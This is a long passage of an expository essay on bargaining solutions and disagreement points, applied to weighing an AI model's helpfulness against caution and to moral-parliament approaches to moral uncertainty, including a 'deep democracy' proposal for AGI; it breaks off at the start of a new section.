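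The alternating-offers model shows why this can be a mistake. If the helpfulness and caution negotiators get nothing until they agree, and only impatience pushes them to settle, they end up at about (5, 2.5). If the helpfulness negotiator could leave at any time and get 4, the threat to leave wouldn't be credible, because 4 is less than 5, and the agreement would stay at (5, 2.5). Treating the outside option as part of d would predict (7, 1.5). If leaving were worth 6, the caution negotiator would have to offer 6, and they would settle at (6, 2). Treating 6 as part of d would predict (8, 1). An outside option therefore sets a minimum for the agreement and has no effect if the agreement already meets it.

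The result changes if the talks might collapse against both sides' wishes. The disagreement point d should then be what each side would get after a collapse, because a collapse can happen without either side choosing to leave. For this reason, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky matched the disagreement point to whatever gives the negotiators a reason to settle.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested the prediction that outside options don't matter unless a bargainer would otherwise leave. The prediction performed well compared with the conventional method of using the outside options as the disagreement point d.

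Objectives can't leave a negotiation, but the distinction still gives the company two ways to use last year's assistant, which scored (6, 1). If the company takes those scores as d, the Nash solution is (7, 1.5), and both scores improve. If it keeps d at (0, 0) and only requires that neither score fall below last year's, the solution is (6, 2), and only caution improves. The second approach seems better if the company has promised not to make anything worse but doesn't think last year's balance was fair. The first makes more sense if both sides have a legitimate claim to what they already have.

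### Axioms about the disagreement point

The axioms behind the three rules mostly concern changes in the feasible set. One can also ask how a good rule should respond when the disagreement point d changes and the feasible set stays fixed.

Thomson's *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987) shows that when one bargainer's disagreement utility rises and everything else stays the same, the best-known solutions give that bargainer more. The economist Bossert explains that this seems reasonable because a better fallback should increase someone's bargaining power, so they should at least not lose from it. All three rules pass this test, so it doesn't help the company choose between them.

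Thomson also considered a stronger condition, that nobody else should gain when one bargainer's fallback rises. With two bargainers, this follows from the weaker condition if the outcome is on the frontier, but with three it can fail. Suppose the company can choose any lottery over two policies, which score (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0.5) on helpfulness, caution and speed. With every fallback at zero, the Nash solution gives a speed score of 0.79. Raising helpfulness's fallback to 0.2 makes the first policy more likely and raises the speed score to 0.82, although speed's own fallback hasn't changed.

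The egalitarian solution satisfies the stronger condition. If another bargainer gained more than before, the common gain would have risen, and everyone would be better off than at the old solution. But then the old solution would not have been the best feasible outcome with equal gains. The rules do differ here, although it is hard to see why speed should not benefit when it favours the same policy as helpfulness.

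Another condition requires the recommendation to stay the same when the disagreement point d moves along a straight line towards the recommended compromise. Suppose a manager might impose that compromise if the two sides fail to agree. Disagreement is then a gamble between d and the compromise, so its expected utilities lie on the line between them. It would be odd if this changed the recommendation. *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms* (Peters and van Damme, 1991) uses this condition as its main axiom to derive the Nash solution without independence of irrelevant alternatives. Someone who rejects independence of irrelevant alternatives, Nash's most disputed axiom, can therefore still have a reason to accept his rule.

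The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails the condition, since its answer to the budget problem moved from 62 to 64 per cent when d moved halfway towards it. Peters and van Damme also characterise a related rule, the continuous Raiffa solution, in which d moves gradually towards the ideal point, which is updated as d moves, until d reaches the frontier. In the budget problem, this rule gives the first objective about 65 per cent.

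The egalitarian solution also satisfies this condition, because moving d towards an outcome with equal gains reduces both gains equally and leaves the solution unchanged. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) combines the condition with other axioms, including one that makes a bargainer lose whenever another's fallback improves, and shows that only the weighted egalitarian solutions satisfy them all. Choosing between the Nash and egalitarian solutions therefore depends on the other axioms, especially whether the units of utility should matter.

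When d is not yet known, one party may prefer to wait rather than agree now. Suppose that in the budget problem the first objective's fallback is 0, and the second's will be either 0 or 0.5, with equal chances. The parties can wait to find out, or they can agree now using the average, 0.25. Under the Nash solution, waiting gives expected utilities of 0.539 and 0.672, while agreeing now gives 0.556 and 0.667, so the second objective's representative would rather wait. The same is true under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, where waiting gives the second objective 0.694 and agreeing now gives it 0.680.

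Under the egalitarian solution, agreeing now gives the two sides 0.475 and 0.725, and waiting gives them 0.470 and 0.720, so both prefer to agree early. Neither side can lose by agreeing early under this rule, because the average of the two later outcomes is feasible and gives both sides equal gains over the average fallback.

The Nash solution satisfies a narrower condition. If the frontier has no corners and the average of the later outcomes is on the frontier, early agreement gives exactly that average. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count Chun and Thomson's 1990 work on uncertain disagreement points among the axiomatic justifications of the Nash solution. In the assistant example, timing makes no difference under any of the rules because the frontier is straight. But suppose a company has a curved frontier and is waiting to hear what a regulator would do if the company released nothing. If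 the company wants both teams to settle early, it has a reason to prefer the egalitarian solution.

### How far people respond to disagreement payoffs

When two risk-neutral people divide a fixed sum of money, all three rules give each person their disagreement payoff plus half of what is left. If they are dividing £10 and their disagreement payoffs are £6 and £2, they should get £7 and £3. Raising one person's disagreement payoff by £1 should raise their share by 50p and lower the other person's by 50p. The sizes of these two effects add up to 1, so actual bargaining can be compared with the theory on a single scale.

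In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) randomly drew fallbacks of between 5 and 45 per cent of the total in each round. Players made simultaneous demands in some sessions, as in Nash's 1953 game, and exchanged proposals freely in others. The combined effect of the two players' fallbacks was about 0.4 with simultaneous demands and about 0.6 with free bargaining. Experience and moderate changes in the stakes made little difference. Standard models of self-interested players couldn't explain the result, even allowing for risk aversion, but a simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs could.

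Players might ignore fallbacks they see as pure luck. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) therefore had 176 participants earn theirs. Before bargaining over £10, participants spent five minutes converting letters into numbers, and each completed word added 15p to their fallback. One member of each pair had shorter words, so the fallbacks usually differed. In about a quarter of the 440 pairs, one person's fallback was more than £5, so that person would lose money by agreeing to an equal split.

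The combined effects among pairs who agreed were:

| | Simultaneous demands | Free bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Both fallbacks £5 or less | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| One fallback above £5 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

Anbarci and Feltovich could rule out the predicted value of 1 in every case except the last, free bargaining with one fallback above £5. When an equal split would have left nobody worse off than no deal, 54 per cent of agreements under simultaneous demands and 42 per cent under free bargaining were equal splits. When it would have left one person worse off, the figures fell to 5 and 8 per cent. So many people took account of their fallbacks only when an equal split would have left someone worse off.

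Earning the fallback seems to have mattered less. The weak response in the top row resembles that in the earlier experiment, where fallbacks were random, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. Anbarci and Feltovich mention a later working paper by Feltovich that compared earned and random fallbacks directly and found a small but significant increase with earned ones.

Other experiments also found that people respond less to the disagreement point than the theory predicts. Fischer and colleagues (2007) used eleven pairs of disagreement payoffs and found a response about three-quarters of the predicted size. Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied several sources of bargaining power and found a response between 48 and 88 per cent of the predicted size, depending on the measure. In Hoffman and Spitzer (1982), many pairs who bargained face to face split the money equally, even though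 one person could get about 80 per cent of the total without an agreement. This may be largely because participants knew whom they were dealing with and had to sign their agreement together.

These results suggest that people affected by the assistant may not accept a large advantage for one objective just because it started with a better fallback. They don't show that the company should give d less weight. Anbarci and Feltovich leave open whether people prefer equal splits because they are fair or because they are an obvious place to agree, and the second reason has little relevance to two scores. If the company thinks helpfulness's fallback of 4 is only partly legitimate, it could count it as 2. The Nash solution would then be (6, 2), halfway between the results of ignoring the fallback and accepting it in full.

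## Bargaining between moral theories in a moral parliament

The two bargainers can also be moral theories. Someone may know all the relevant facts and still be unsure what morality requires, which philosophers call moral uncertainty. Such a person has to act while having some credence, or degree of confidence, in each of several theories.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a diner called Kira who must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Her credences are:

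- 40 per cent in a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most
- 30 per cent in a utilitarianism that also counts pigs but not clams, which favours the linguine
- 10 per cent in a utilitarianism that counts all animals, which favours the curry
- 20 per cent in the view that eating pork is always wrong, which permits the linguine and the curry

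If Kira follows the theory she finds most plausible, she orders the pie, although she is 60 per cent sure that this is wrong. The result of this rule also depends on how she divides up theories. Someone with 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 10 per cent in egoism would have to act as an egoist if she split her credence in utilitarianism equally among ten versions of it. If Kira picks the option most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50 per cent chance of being permissible. Neither rule takes account of how serious a mistake would be.

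The leading approach is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a theory. Kira would multiply a dish's choiceworthiness under each theory by her credence in that theory, add up the results and order the dish with the highest total. Newberry and Ord think this would probably be the curry, because under the theories that count against the other dishes, far more is at stake than a slightly less enjoyable dinner.

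This is a weighted sum with credences as weights, so it has the same problem with units as a weighted sum of helpfulness and caution. It requires comparing the wrongness of breaking an absolute ban on pork with a loss of human pleasure, and many philosophers doubt that such comparisons make sense. Defenders can normalise the theories, for instance by giving each theory's scores the same range or variance across the options.

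Another objection is that a theory can dominate the sum just by assigning enormous stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer. She has read that there are about 10^19 insects alive, over a billion times the number of humans. That number more than makes up for her tiny credence that insects are sentient, so she devotes almost all her time and money to a project she is nearly certain is worthless. Philosophers call this fanaticism, though they disagree about whether it is a mistake.

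### A parliament that votes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a different approach in a 2009 blog post, which Greaves quotes in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and you act on the result. Greaves points out that the proposal doesn't specify how the bargaining and voting work.

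Newberry and Ord propose proportional-chances voting, in which each delegate casts one vote and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Before the vote, delegates can trade support on different issues, suggest new options or agree on a compromise. Because every vote changes the odds, even a large majority has a reason to make concessions to a small minority. If the option with the most votes always won, one theory's delegates would never need to compromise once they made up 51 per cent of the parliament.

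The drawback is that an option almost everyone rejects could win the draw. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest that the delegates should bargain and vote believing that a lottery will decide, but that the option with the most votes should then win. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but we can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't. In Kira's parliament, 60 of the 100 delegates oppose the pie and none strongly objects to the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win.

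They also acknowledge that a parliament's choices can be inconsistent. Suppose three theories with equal credence rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. In pairwise votes, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

A more basic gap is that the voting method gives the delegates a reason to look for a deal but doesn't determine which deal they will make. Bargaining theory can fill this gap, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use it without any voting.

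### Credences as exponents

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the asymmetric Nash solution, which raises each gain to an exponent and maximises the product. Here the exponents are the credences in the two theories, p1 and p2, and utility means choiceworthiness. The result doesn't depend on how one counts theories. Splitting a theory with 60 per cent credence into two identical versions with 30 per cent each leaves the product unchanged, because x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6. The solution also doesn't require comparing units of choiceworthiness between theories. The egalitarian solution would require such comparisons. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't explore that solution or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

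When there are only two options and the theories disagree about them, the model takes no account of the stakes. Greaves considers someone with 90 per cent credence that eating meat is permissible and marginally better than refraining, and 10 per cent credence that it is seriously wrong. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would probably mean refraining. To apply the Nash solution, we can score each theory's preferred option 1 and its other option 0, so the anti-utopia point is (0, 0). If d is at that point and λ is the probability of eating meat, the solution maximises λ^0.9 × (1 − λ)^0.1, which gives λ = 0.9, the same as the random dictator lottery. Setting d at the random dictator point gives the same answer.

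The word "seriously" has had no effect because there are only two options. Each theory therefore has only one difference in utility, and scale invariance lets us set that difference to 1. A theory can show that it cares more about one thing than another only when there are more options or when several decisions are negotiated together.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with three options, which score (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), with d at (0, 0). They report that the middle option wins for any credence in the first theory between 0.3 and 0.7. To see why, start at (0.7, 0.7) and add a small chance of (1, 0). For each percentage point of probability, the first theory's utility rises by 0.003 and the second's falls by 0.007. Both start from 0.7, so the move increases the weighted product only if

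p1 × 0.3 > (1 − p1) × 0.7

which requires p1 to be above 0.7. By symmetry, moving towards (0, 1) helps only if p1 is below 0.3. If p1 is 0.8, the solution is a lottery with a one-third chance of (1, 0) and a two-thirds chance of the middle option. Its expected utilities are (0.8, 0.47), compared with (0.8, 0.2) for the random dictator lottery.

However, maximising expected choiceworthiness also selects the middle option in the same range if the scores are comparable without rescaling. The middle option always has an expected score of 0.7, while the other two have expected scores of p1 and 1 − p1. The approaches differ mainly outside that range, where the Nash solution shifts gradually and the weighted sum jumps to an extreme.

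Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament can also choose compromises that no weighted sum could select. If the middle option scored (0.45, 0.45), one of the extremes would have an expected score of at least 0.5 whatever the credences, so a weighted sum would never select the middle option. But a coin toss between the extremes gives (0.5, 0.5), so the Nash solution wouldn't select it either. The parliament's advantage therefore depends on it being unable or unwilling to use lotteries.

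Greaves also notes a flaw in the model. A theory on which all outcomes are equally good always has a gain of zero. If someone has any credence in such a theory, the product is zero for every option, so all options tie. One could leave the theory out, but nothing in the model justifies doing so.

### How a theory with one per cent credence can win

The Nash solution prevents the fanaticism in Heiyau's case. Multiplying all of the insect theory's utilities by a billion doesn't change the outcome, because the solution doesn't depend on the units in which each theory's utility is measured. But a theory with little credence can still prevail because the disagreement point d is very bad for its rival.

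Suppose you have 99 per cent credence in a theory that favours option a, and 1 per cent in one that favours option b. We can find out when the rule picks b outright by starting there and adding a small probability of a. This raises the first theory's gain by some percentage and lowers the second's by another. The rule weights these percentages by the credences, so it stays at b if

p2 × (u2(b) − u2(a)) / (u2(b) − d2) ≥ p1 × (u1(a) − u1(b)) / (u1(b) − d1)

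Checking a small change is enough, because each further increase in the probability of *a* gives the first theory a smaller percentage gain and the second a larger percentage loss. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt state the same condition in rearranged form, with a strict inequality.

Suppose the first theory gives a, b and d utilities of 1, 0 and −200, and the second gives them 0, 1 and 0. The left side is 0.01 × 1/1 = 0.01, and the right side is 0.99 × 1/200, or about 0.005. So the rule picks b, even though you are 99 per cent sure that a is better. For the first theory, b is already a gain of 200 over d, and moving to a would increase that gain by only 0.5 per cent.

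With d at (0, 0), the rule gives b a probability of 1 per cent, matching the credence. Each point by which d gets worse for the first theory adds one percentage point, so b's probability is 51 per cent when d is −50 for that theory and 100 per cent at −99. Maximising expected choiceworthiness, which critics call fanatical, would favour a by 0.99 to 0.01 on the same numbers, so in this case the bargaining approach gives more power to an implausible theory.

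Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it isn't surprising that a theory with such a weak bargaining position loses, but that this won't reassure anyone who dislikes fanaticism. They are unsure whether real cases meet the condition. Whether they do depends on the disagreement point d. If d is the random dictator point, the first theory's fallback is 0.99, and the 1 per cent theory can't get b with a probability above 1 per cent. If d is the anti-utopia point, an extra option that scores −200 for the first theory and 0 for the second is enough for b to win, unless each theory's worst score is taken over the Pareto frontier only.

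### A divided budget or a weighted coin

James is a donor torn between poverty relief and animal welfare, and his case seems to favour the Nash solution. If the value of each cause rises in proportion to the money it receives, he maximises expected choiceworthiness by giving everything to one of them, unless the two have equal expected value. Many people would rather split the money. With the disagreement point d at the anti-utopia point, the Nash solution divides the budget in proportion to his credences.

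But under the rule, a weighted coin toss for the whole budget is just as good as splitting it, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt such donors would accept the coin toss. They conclude that the rule doesn't capture the reason for splitting.

The Nash solution hedges against disagreement between theories but not against uncertainty about outcomes. Suppose one act always scores (2, 1), while another has equal chances of scoring (2, 1) or (1, 2). The second has expected scores of (1.5, 1.5), so with equal credences in the theories and d at (0, 0), it wins by a product of 2.25 to 2. Because only expected scores count, an act that every theory regards as a gamble between a superb outcome and a terrible one can do as well as an act that every theory regards as safe. Greaves adds that people want to hedge when they are unsure about facts, such as which of two charities is more effective, but the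 Nash solution doesn't support hedging there.

A supporter could reply that if everyone with James's doubts tossed a coin, their combined donations would still be divided. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this confuses moral uncertainty with a problem of coordination between donors. A simpler reply is to leave lotteries out of James's options, since dividing the budget already provides every compromise between the extremes. Leaving them out gives the right answer in his case but doesn't explain why splitting the budget is better than tossing a coin.

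In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged the bargaining approach inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, because of how bargaining treats risk and because its answer can change if one bargains over several decisions together. They thought the best reason to disagree with them was that bargaining resists fanaticism. Their 2024 article is more favourable. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, quote its conclusion that the approach is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, had already tentatively argued that bargaining was the better approach.

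### The moral marketplace

Kaczmarek and colleagues build the intuition that James should split his money into the disagreement point. In their Moral Marketplace Theory, each moral theory has a representative who owns a share of your resources equal to your credence in that theory. The representatives may spend their shares as they like or make contracts with one another. The disagreement point is the outcome if each spends their share on their favourite cause. If both can do better, the ordinary Nash solution with equal exponents determines the contract.

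The first example is Jane, who is torn between funding deworming pills for distant children and local soup kitchens. Neither representative values the other's cause enough to make a deal worthwhile, so Jane splits her fortune in proportion to her credences. If she instead maximised expected choiceworthiness, with 60 per cent credence that deworming is five times as valuable per dollar as soup kitchens and 40 per cent credence in the reverse, she would give everything to deworming.

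A case called Procreation shows why the representatives need contracts. Jane now has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, on which creating anyone is wrong. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or malaria nets. If f, c and m are the fractions of her money that go to each, the utilities are

total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

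anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

If each representative spends half the money on its favourite programme, the two programmes cancel out and the disagreement point d is (0, 0). If they spend everything on malaria nets instead, each gets 3. The product of gains is 9m² − 100(f − c)², where m is the share of the money spent on nets and f and c are the shares spent on the two favourite programmes. This is largest when m = 1, so Jane should spend everything on nets. The problem is symmetric, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions give the same answer.

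Here, the credences affect the result only through d. If Jane has 60 per cent credence in total utilitarianism, d becomes (2, −2), and the Nash solution moves about 12 per cent of the money from nets to the fertility programme. Plant suggests that a theory with £1,000 might refuse to compromise with an opposing theory that has only £1. That is true of a compromise that uses all the money, but both theories would still gain if each moved £1 from its own programme to nets, because those two pounds would otherwise cancel out.

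Kaczmarek and colleagues also claim that their theory avoids an excessively demanding morality. In their example, George has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car, but the same money would save a child's life if he gave it to a malaria charity. He is fairly confident in common-sense morality, which permits either choice, but has some credence in Peter Singer's view that he must donate. Many approaches require him to donate because it is the only option he is certain isn't wrong. In the marketplace, the common-sense representative is indifferent to how it spends its share. It has nothing to gain, so the Nash product is zero for every contract, as in Greaves's problem of the theory that values all outcomes equally. Kaczmarek and colleagues stipulate that either use of the common-sense share is acceptable, so George may donate everything or only the share that belongs to Singer's view.

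A proportional split is easier to understand than an anti-utopia point, and it usually protects a theory with high credence. With independent causes, a theory with 99 per cent credence can always spend 99 per cent of the money. Still, the low-credence condition could apply if a small share were enough to do great damage according to another theory. If 1 per cent of the budget could fund something catastrophic according to the main theory, that theory would have to give up a lot to prevent it. The split also assumes that credence in a theory entitles it to resources. Kaczmarek and colleagues support this by analogy with property rights in a market, but someone could accept that credences matter without treating them like ownership.

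### Choices that no one can divide

Some choices don't involve a budget. In the case called Mining Safari, giraffes are trapped in one flooding shaft and canaries in another. You have equal credence in Singer's utilitarianism, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's view, on which it counts a quarter as much. Blocking a shaft saves the animals inside it but drowns those in the other. If you block neither, some of each survive. Partially blocking both kills them all. Kaczmarek and colleagues assign these utilities:

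| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A (saves 10 giraffes) | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B (saves 20 canaries) | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partially block both | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the bricks equally between the shafts would be absurd, because both theories rank that option last. Instead, each representative gets a chance of deciding equal to the credence in its theory. Without a deal, a coin toss decides which shaft to block, so the disagreement point d is (15, 7.5). Both representatives prefer to agree in advance to block neither shaft, which is worth (16, 8) and is the Nash solution.

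Kaczmarek and colleagues do not apply the other two rules, but their solutions are easy to calculate. The largest gains that leave the other side no worse off than d are 1.67 for Singer's view and 0.83 for Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft gives each theory 60 per cent of its largest gain, so it is also the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The egalitarian solution requires equal gains, but blocking neither shaft, worth (16, 8), gives gains of 1 and 0.5. The egalitarian solution is therefore a lottery that blocks shaft A with probability 1/16 and otherwise blocks neither, worth about (15.6, 8.1). This egalitarian result depends on counting a giraffe's life as 1 on both views. If Kagan's utilities were twice as large, blocking neither would give equal gains, and all three rules would choose it.

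Expected choiceworthiness depends on the same comparison. With the utilities in the table, blocking shaft B has the highest expected choiceworthiness, at 12.5 against 12 for blocking neither. If we scale both theories to the same range, blocking neither has the highest. The result also depends on the numbers in the example. In the story, six giraffes and twelve canaries survive if you block neither shaft, which would give utilities of 18 and 9 instead of 16 and 8. Blocking neither would still be the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but it would also have the highest unscaled expected choiceworthiness.

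In the case called Trolley, you can stop a runaway trolley from killing two strangers by pushing a man named George in front of it. You have 10 per cent credence in a theory that tells you to push him and 90 per cent in one that forbids it. One representative wants to raise the probability of pushing and the other wants to lower it, so they cannot agree on a change, and you push George with the 10 per cent probability set by the lottery.

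Kaczmarek and colleagues offer two answers when the representatives agree on a lottery. You can accept the lottery, which one of them finds plausible and another finds "wildly unattractive". Or you can let the representatives bargain as if the lottery will decide, then take whichever option has the highest probability under their agreement. If several options tie, any of them is acceptable. Under this second answer, you would not push George. It resembles Newberry and Ord's proposal of an imaginary lottery followed by a majority decision.

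The second answer, taking the likelier option, avoids killing someone on the basis of a theory you think is probably false, but the theory with less credence may then have no effect on what you do. Suppose you have 90 per cent credence in Singer's view in the mining case. The disagreement point is (19, 5.5), and the Nash solution blocks shaft B with a probability of about 79 per cent and neither shaft otherwise. Taking the likelier option means blocking shaft B, as you would if you were certain that Singer was right, so Kagan's representative never receives the chance it bargained for. The first answer keeps that chance but requires you to act on the result of the draw.

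### The Moral Parliament Tool

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built a tool that applies several such methods to charitable giving. Users choose how many delegates each worldview gets in a parliament, and the tool divides a budget among hypothetical projects. A worldview includes moral values and attitudes to risk. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* explains that in the tool's version of Nash bargaining, each worldview spends its own share of the budget unless they find an allocation they all prefer. Among those allocations, the tool looks for the one with the largest product of gains. A separate option, Moral Marketplace, combines what each worldview spends from its own share without bargaining, so comparing the two shows what bargaining contributes.

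Bargaining often contributes nothing. Suppose two worldviews each control half the money, have different favourite projects and share a second choice. If a project's value rises in proportion to its funding, each worldview can spend alone and get half of what it would get if all the money went to its favourite. It will therefore agree to pool the money on the second choice only if it considers that project more than half as good as its favourite. A worldview with 80 per cent of the money would need the second choice to be more than 80 per cent as good. Rethink Priorities expects few projects to meet this standard across worldviews that prioritise animals, people alive today or future generations.

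Deals are easier when the worldviews' favourite projects conflict, as in Procreation. A supporter of gun control and a supporter of gun rights might both prefer to give to the poverty charity Oxfam if their donations would otherwise cancel out, even if neither rates Oxfam highly. Worldviews could also make bets about the future or lend each other money until their best opportunities arise. The tool can't represent deals that extend over time, so it probably understates the scope for bargaining.

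Rethink Priorities tested the methods on a parliament that roughly represented the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Based on a 2019 survey, two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. They divided money among nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. The methods gave very different results:

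- Following the most popular worldview favoured the prevention of catastrophes.
- Maximising expected choiceworthiness funded work on shrimp welfare and AI.
- Ranked-choice voting, which eliminates the least popular project in each round, chose shrimp welfare.
- Approval voting, in which delegates support every allocation they find good enough, spread the money across causes.
- Nash bargaining and Moral Marketplace spread it most widely and gave very similar results.

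The default settings assume that each extra dollar given to a project does less good than the last, which encourages spreading the money across projects. But Rethink Priorities found the same general pattern without that assumption. The similarity of the last two methods suggests that the disagreement point largely determined the result. A user who rejected a proportional split as the disagreement point would therefore have little reason to accept the result just because it came from Nash's rule.

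In another test, Rethink Priorities multiplied the scale of one project, a campaign to raise awareness of threats to humanity, by ten. The project then did well under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting. The Nash result doesn't conflict with scale invariance, because multiplying the value of only one project changes how it compares with the others.

Rethink Priorities says in a note that maximising the product of gains brings back the problem of comparing theories. It cites a remark by Kaczmarek and colleagues that the rule favours equal gains, so that (4, 4) beats (2, 6) by 16 to 12. But the first option would win whatever units the two theories used, so we need to compare units across theories only to call its gains equal.

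Rethink Priorities thinks its disagreement point fits a charity whose departments control their own budgets better than it fits one person, who doesn't usually set aside separate money to act on less plausible beliefs.

### "Deep democracy" as a target for advanced AI

John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, extends the idea from one person's theories to the values of everyone affected by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. John proposes that people who want the long-term future to go well give everyone a say, rather than align AGI with their own values. This would work like a real moral parliament and hedge against one mistaken theory taking control. If a few things are astronomically more valuable than everything else, giving many theories some influence also makes the future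 more likely to contain at least some of those things.

In the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, some participants favoured using a Nash bargain to combine people's values. One critic asked whose goal this was, since an individual would presumably do better if AI pursued that individual's own values. Supporters replied that the realistic alternatives include damaging conflict and a dictator whom most people oppose, so a compromise could be better for a large majority. Another critic saw no need for a default and would maximise total utility instead. The reply was that a Nash bargain leaves nobody below the default, which gives everyone a reason to take part.

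That reply makes the choice of default crucial, and participants could not find a satisfactory one. If the default is no future at all, anti-natalists may see nothing to gain from a bargain. If it is more of the same, people who already like the way things are going have disproportionate power. One participant who had worked on a moral parliament reported that when the default was for each worldview to spend its own share of the budget, there were often no good compromises, because everyone preferred the default. Using a neutral zero as the default produced compromises, but many bargainers would have preferred to spend their own share.

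In a numerical example from the same participant, everyone's suffering matters under the first worldview, while mainly local events matter under the second. Measured from the present course of events, option A gives them gains of (2, 10) and option B gives (4, 6), so B has the higher Nash product, 24 to 20. If the default is instead the worst possible outcome, the gains become (10,002, 12) and (10,004, 8), and A wins by about 120,000 to 80,000. The first worldview loses influence because the worst outcome is so terrible by its standards, just as the theory with 99 per cent credence did when its fallback was −200.

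Unlike the theories in one person's head, the people in this bargain could refuse to cooperate, so there is a real default, which is what would happen without an agreement. But nobody knows what that is, and the parties would have an interest in disputing it. A supporter of deep democracy conceded that defaults are a problem, especially with many people and choices, and expected a workable scheme to have to sacrifice someone's interests or one of the desired properties. If it gave up the guarantee that nobody falls below the default, some people would no longer have a reason to take part.

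## One bargain over everything or a bargain for each decision

A moral parliament needs an agenda as well as a default. A bargain between the theories could cover all future decisions at once, or there could be a separate bargain for each decision as it comes up. These two procedures can lead to very different results.

### Jenny's two choices

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show this with the case of Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. According to the first, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, and extinction-risk work is a much better use of the money. According to the second, supporting homeless people is slightly better, and killing is much worse. With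 the utilitarian score first, the four combinations score as follows:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund extinction-risk work | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

For utilitarianism, 1 point depends on the choice about killing and 19 on the donation. For common-sense morality it is the other way round.

Suppose Jenny bargains over all four combinations at once, with the disagreement point d at the anti-utopia point, (−10, −10). Letting two die and funding extinction-risk work yields (9, 9), a gain of 19 for each theory. Moving from there towards (10, −10), common-sense morality would lose 19 points for every point that utilitarianism gained, and the reverse is true of moving towards (−10, 10). The Nash solution is therefore (9, 9). Because the problem is symmetric, the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions are also (9, 9).

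Now suppose Jenny holds a separate bargain for each choice, again starting from the anti-utopia point. As in the meat-eating case, the Nash solution gives each theory a chance equal to her credence in it, so she tosses a fair coin for each choice. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also selects a fair coin, because that gives each theory half of its possible gain. The average result is (0, 0). A quarter of the time, Jenny kills someone and supports homeless people, although both theories rate the opposite combination 18 points higher.

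The separate bargains miss an opportunity to trade across the two decisions. If utilitarianism gave up its 50% chance of getting its way on killing, it would lose 0.5 points and common-sense morality would gain 9.5. If common-sense morality did the same on the donation, it would lose 0.5 and utilitarianism would gain 9.5. Together these concessions raise the payoffs from (0, 0) to (9, 9), but neither side would have reason to make its concession in a bargain over that choice alone.

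Greaves and Cotton-Barratt used equal credences only to simplify the numbers. With 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism, separate bargains give an average of (8, −8), while a single bargain still gives (9, 9), which is better for both theories, even the dominant one.

### Equal gains on each issue

We can also calculate the egalitarian result from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's table, assuming that a point has the same value in both theories. In the choice about killing, utilitarianism can gain at most 1 point over its worst outcome, and common-sense morality can gain at most 19. Their expected gains are equal if Jenny kills the one person with probability 0.95, because 0.95 × 1 = 0.05 × 19. In the choice about donating, she also supports homeless people with probability 0.95.

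So each issue nearly always goes to the theory for which it matters less, because a theory with little at stake needs almost all of the probability to match a small gain for its rival. Each theory gains only 0.95 from each bargain, and the average result is about (−8.1, −8.1), far worse than two coin tosses. The rule equalises gains within each choice, regardless of the reversed stakes in the other. This result depends on starting from the anti-utopia point. If each bargain started from a coin toss instead, all three rules would keep the coin toss, and the average would be (0, 0).

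This is consistent with Kalai's step-by-step condition, which the egalitarian solution satisfies, because that condition concerns successive stages of one decision, in which the earlier options stay open. After the bargain about killing, each theory has gained 0.95, so the new d is (−9.05, −9.05). Equal gains from there lead to (9, 9) only if Jenny can replace her first agreement with one to let two die, which separate bargains don't allow.

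### Whether a weighted sum escapes

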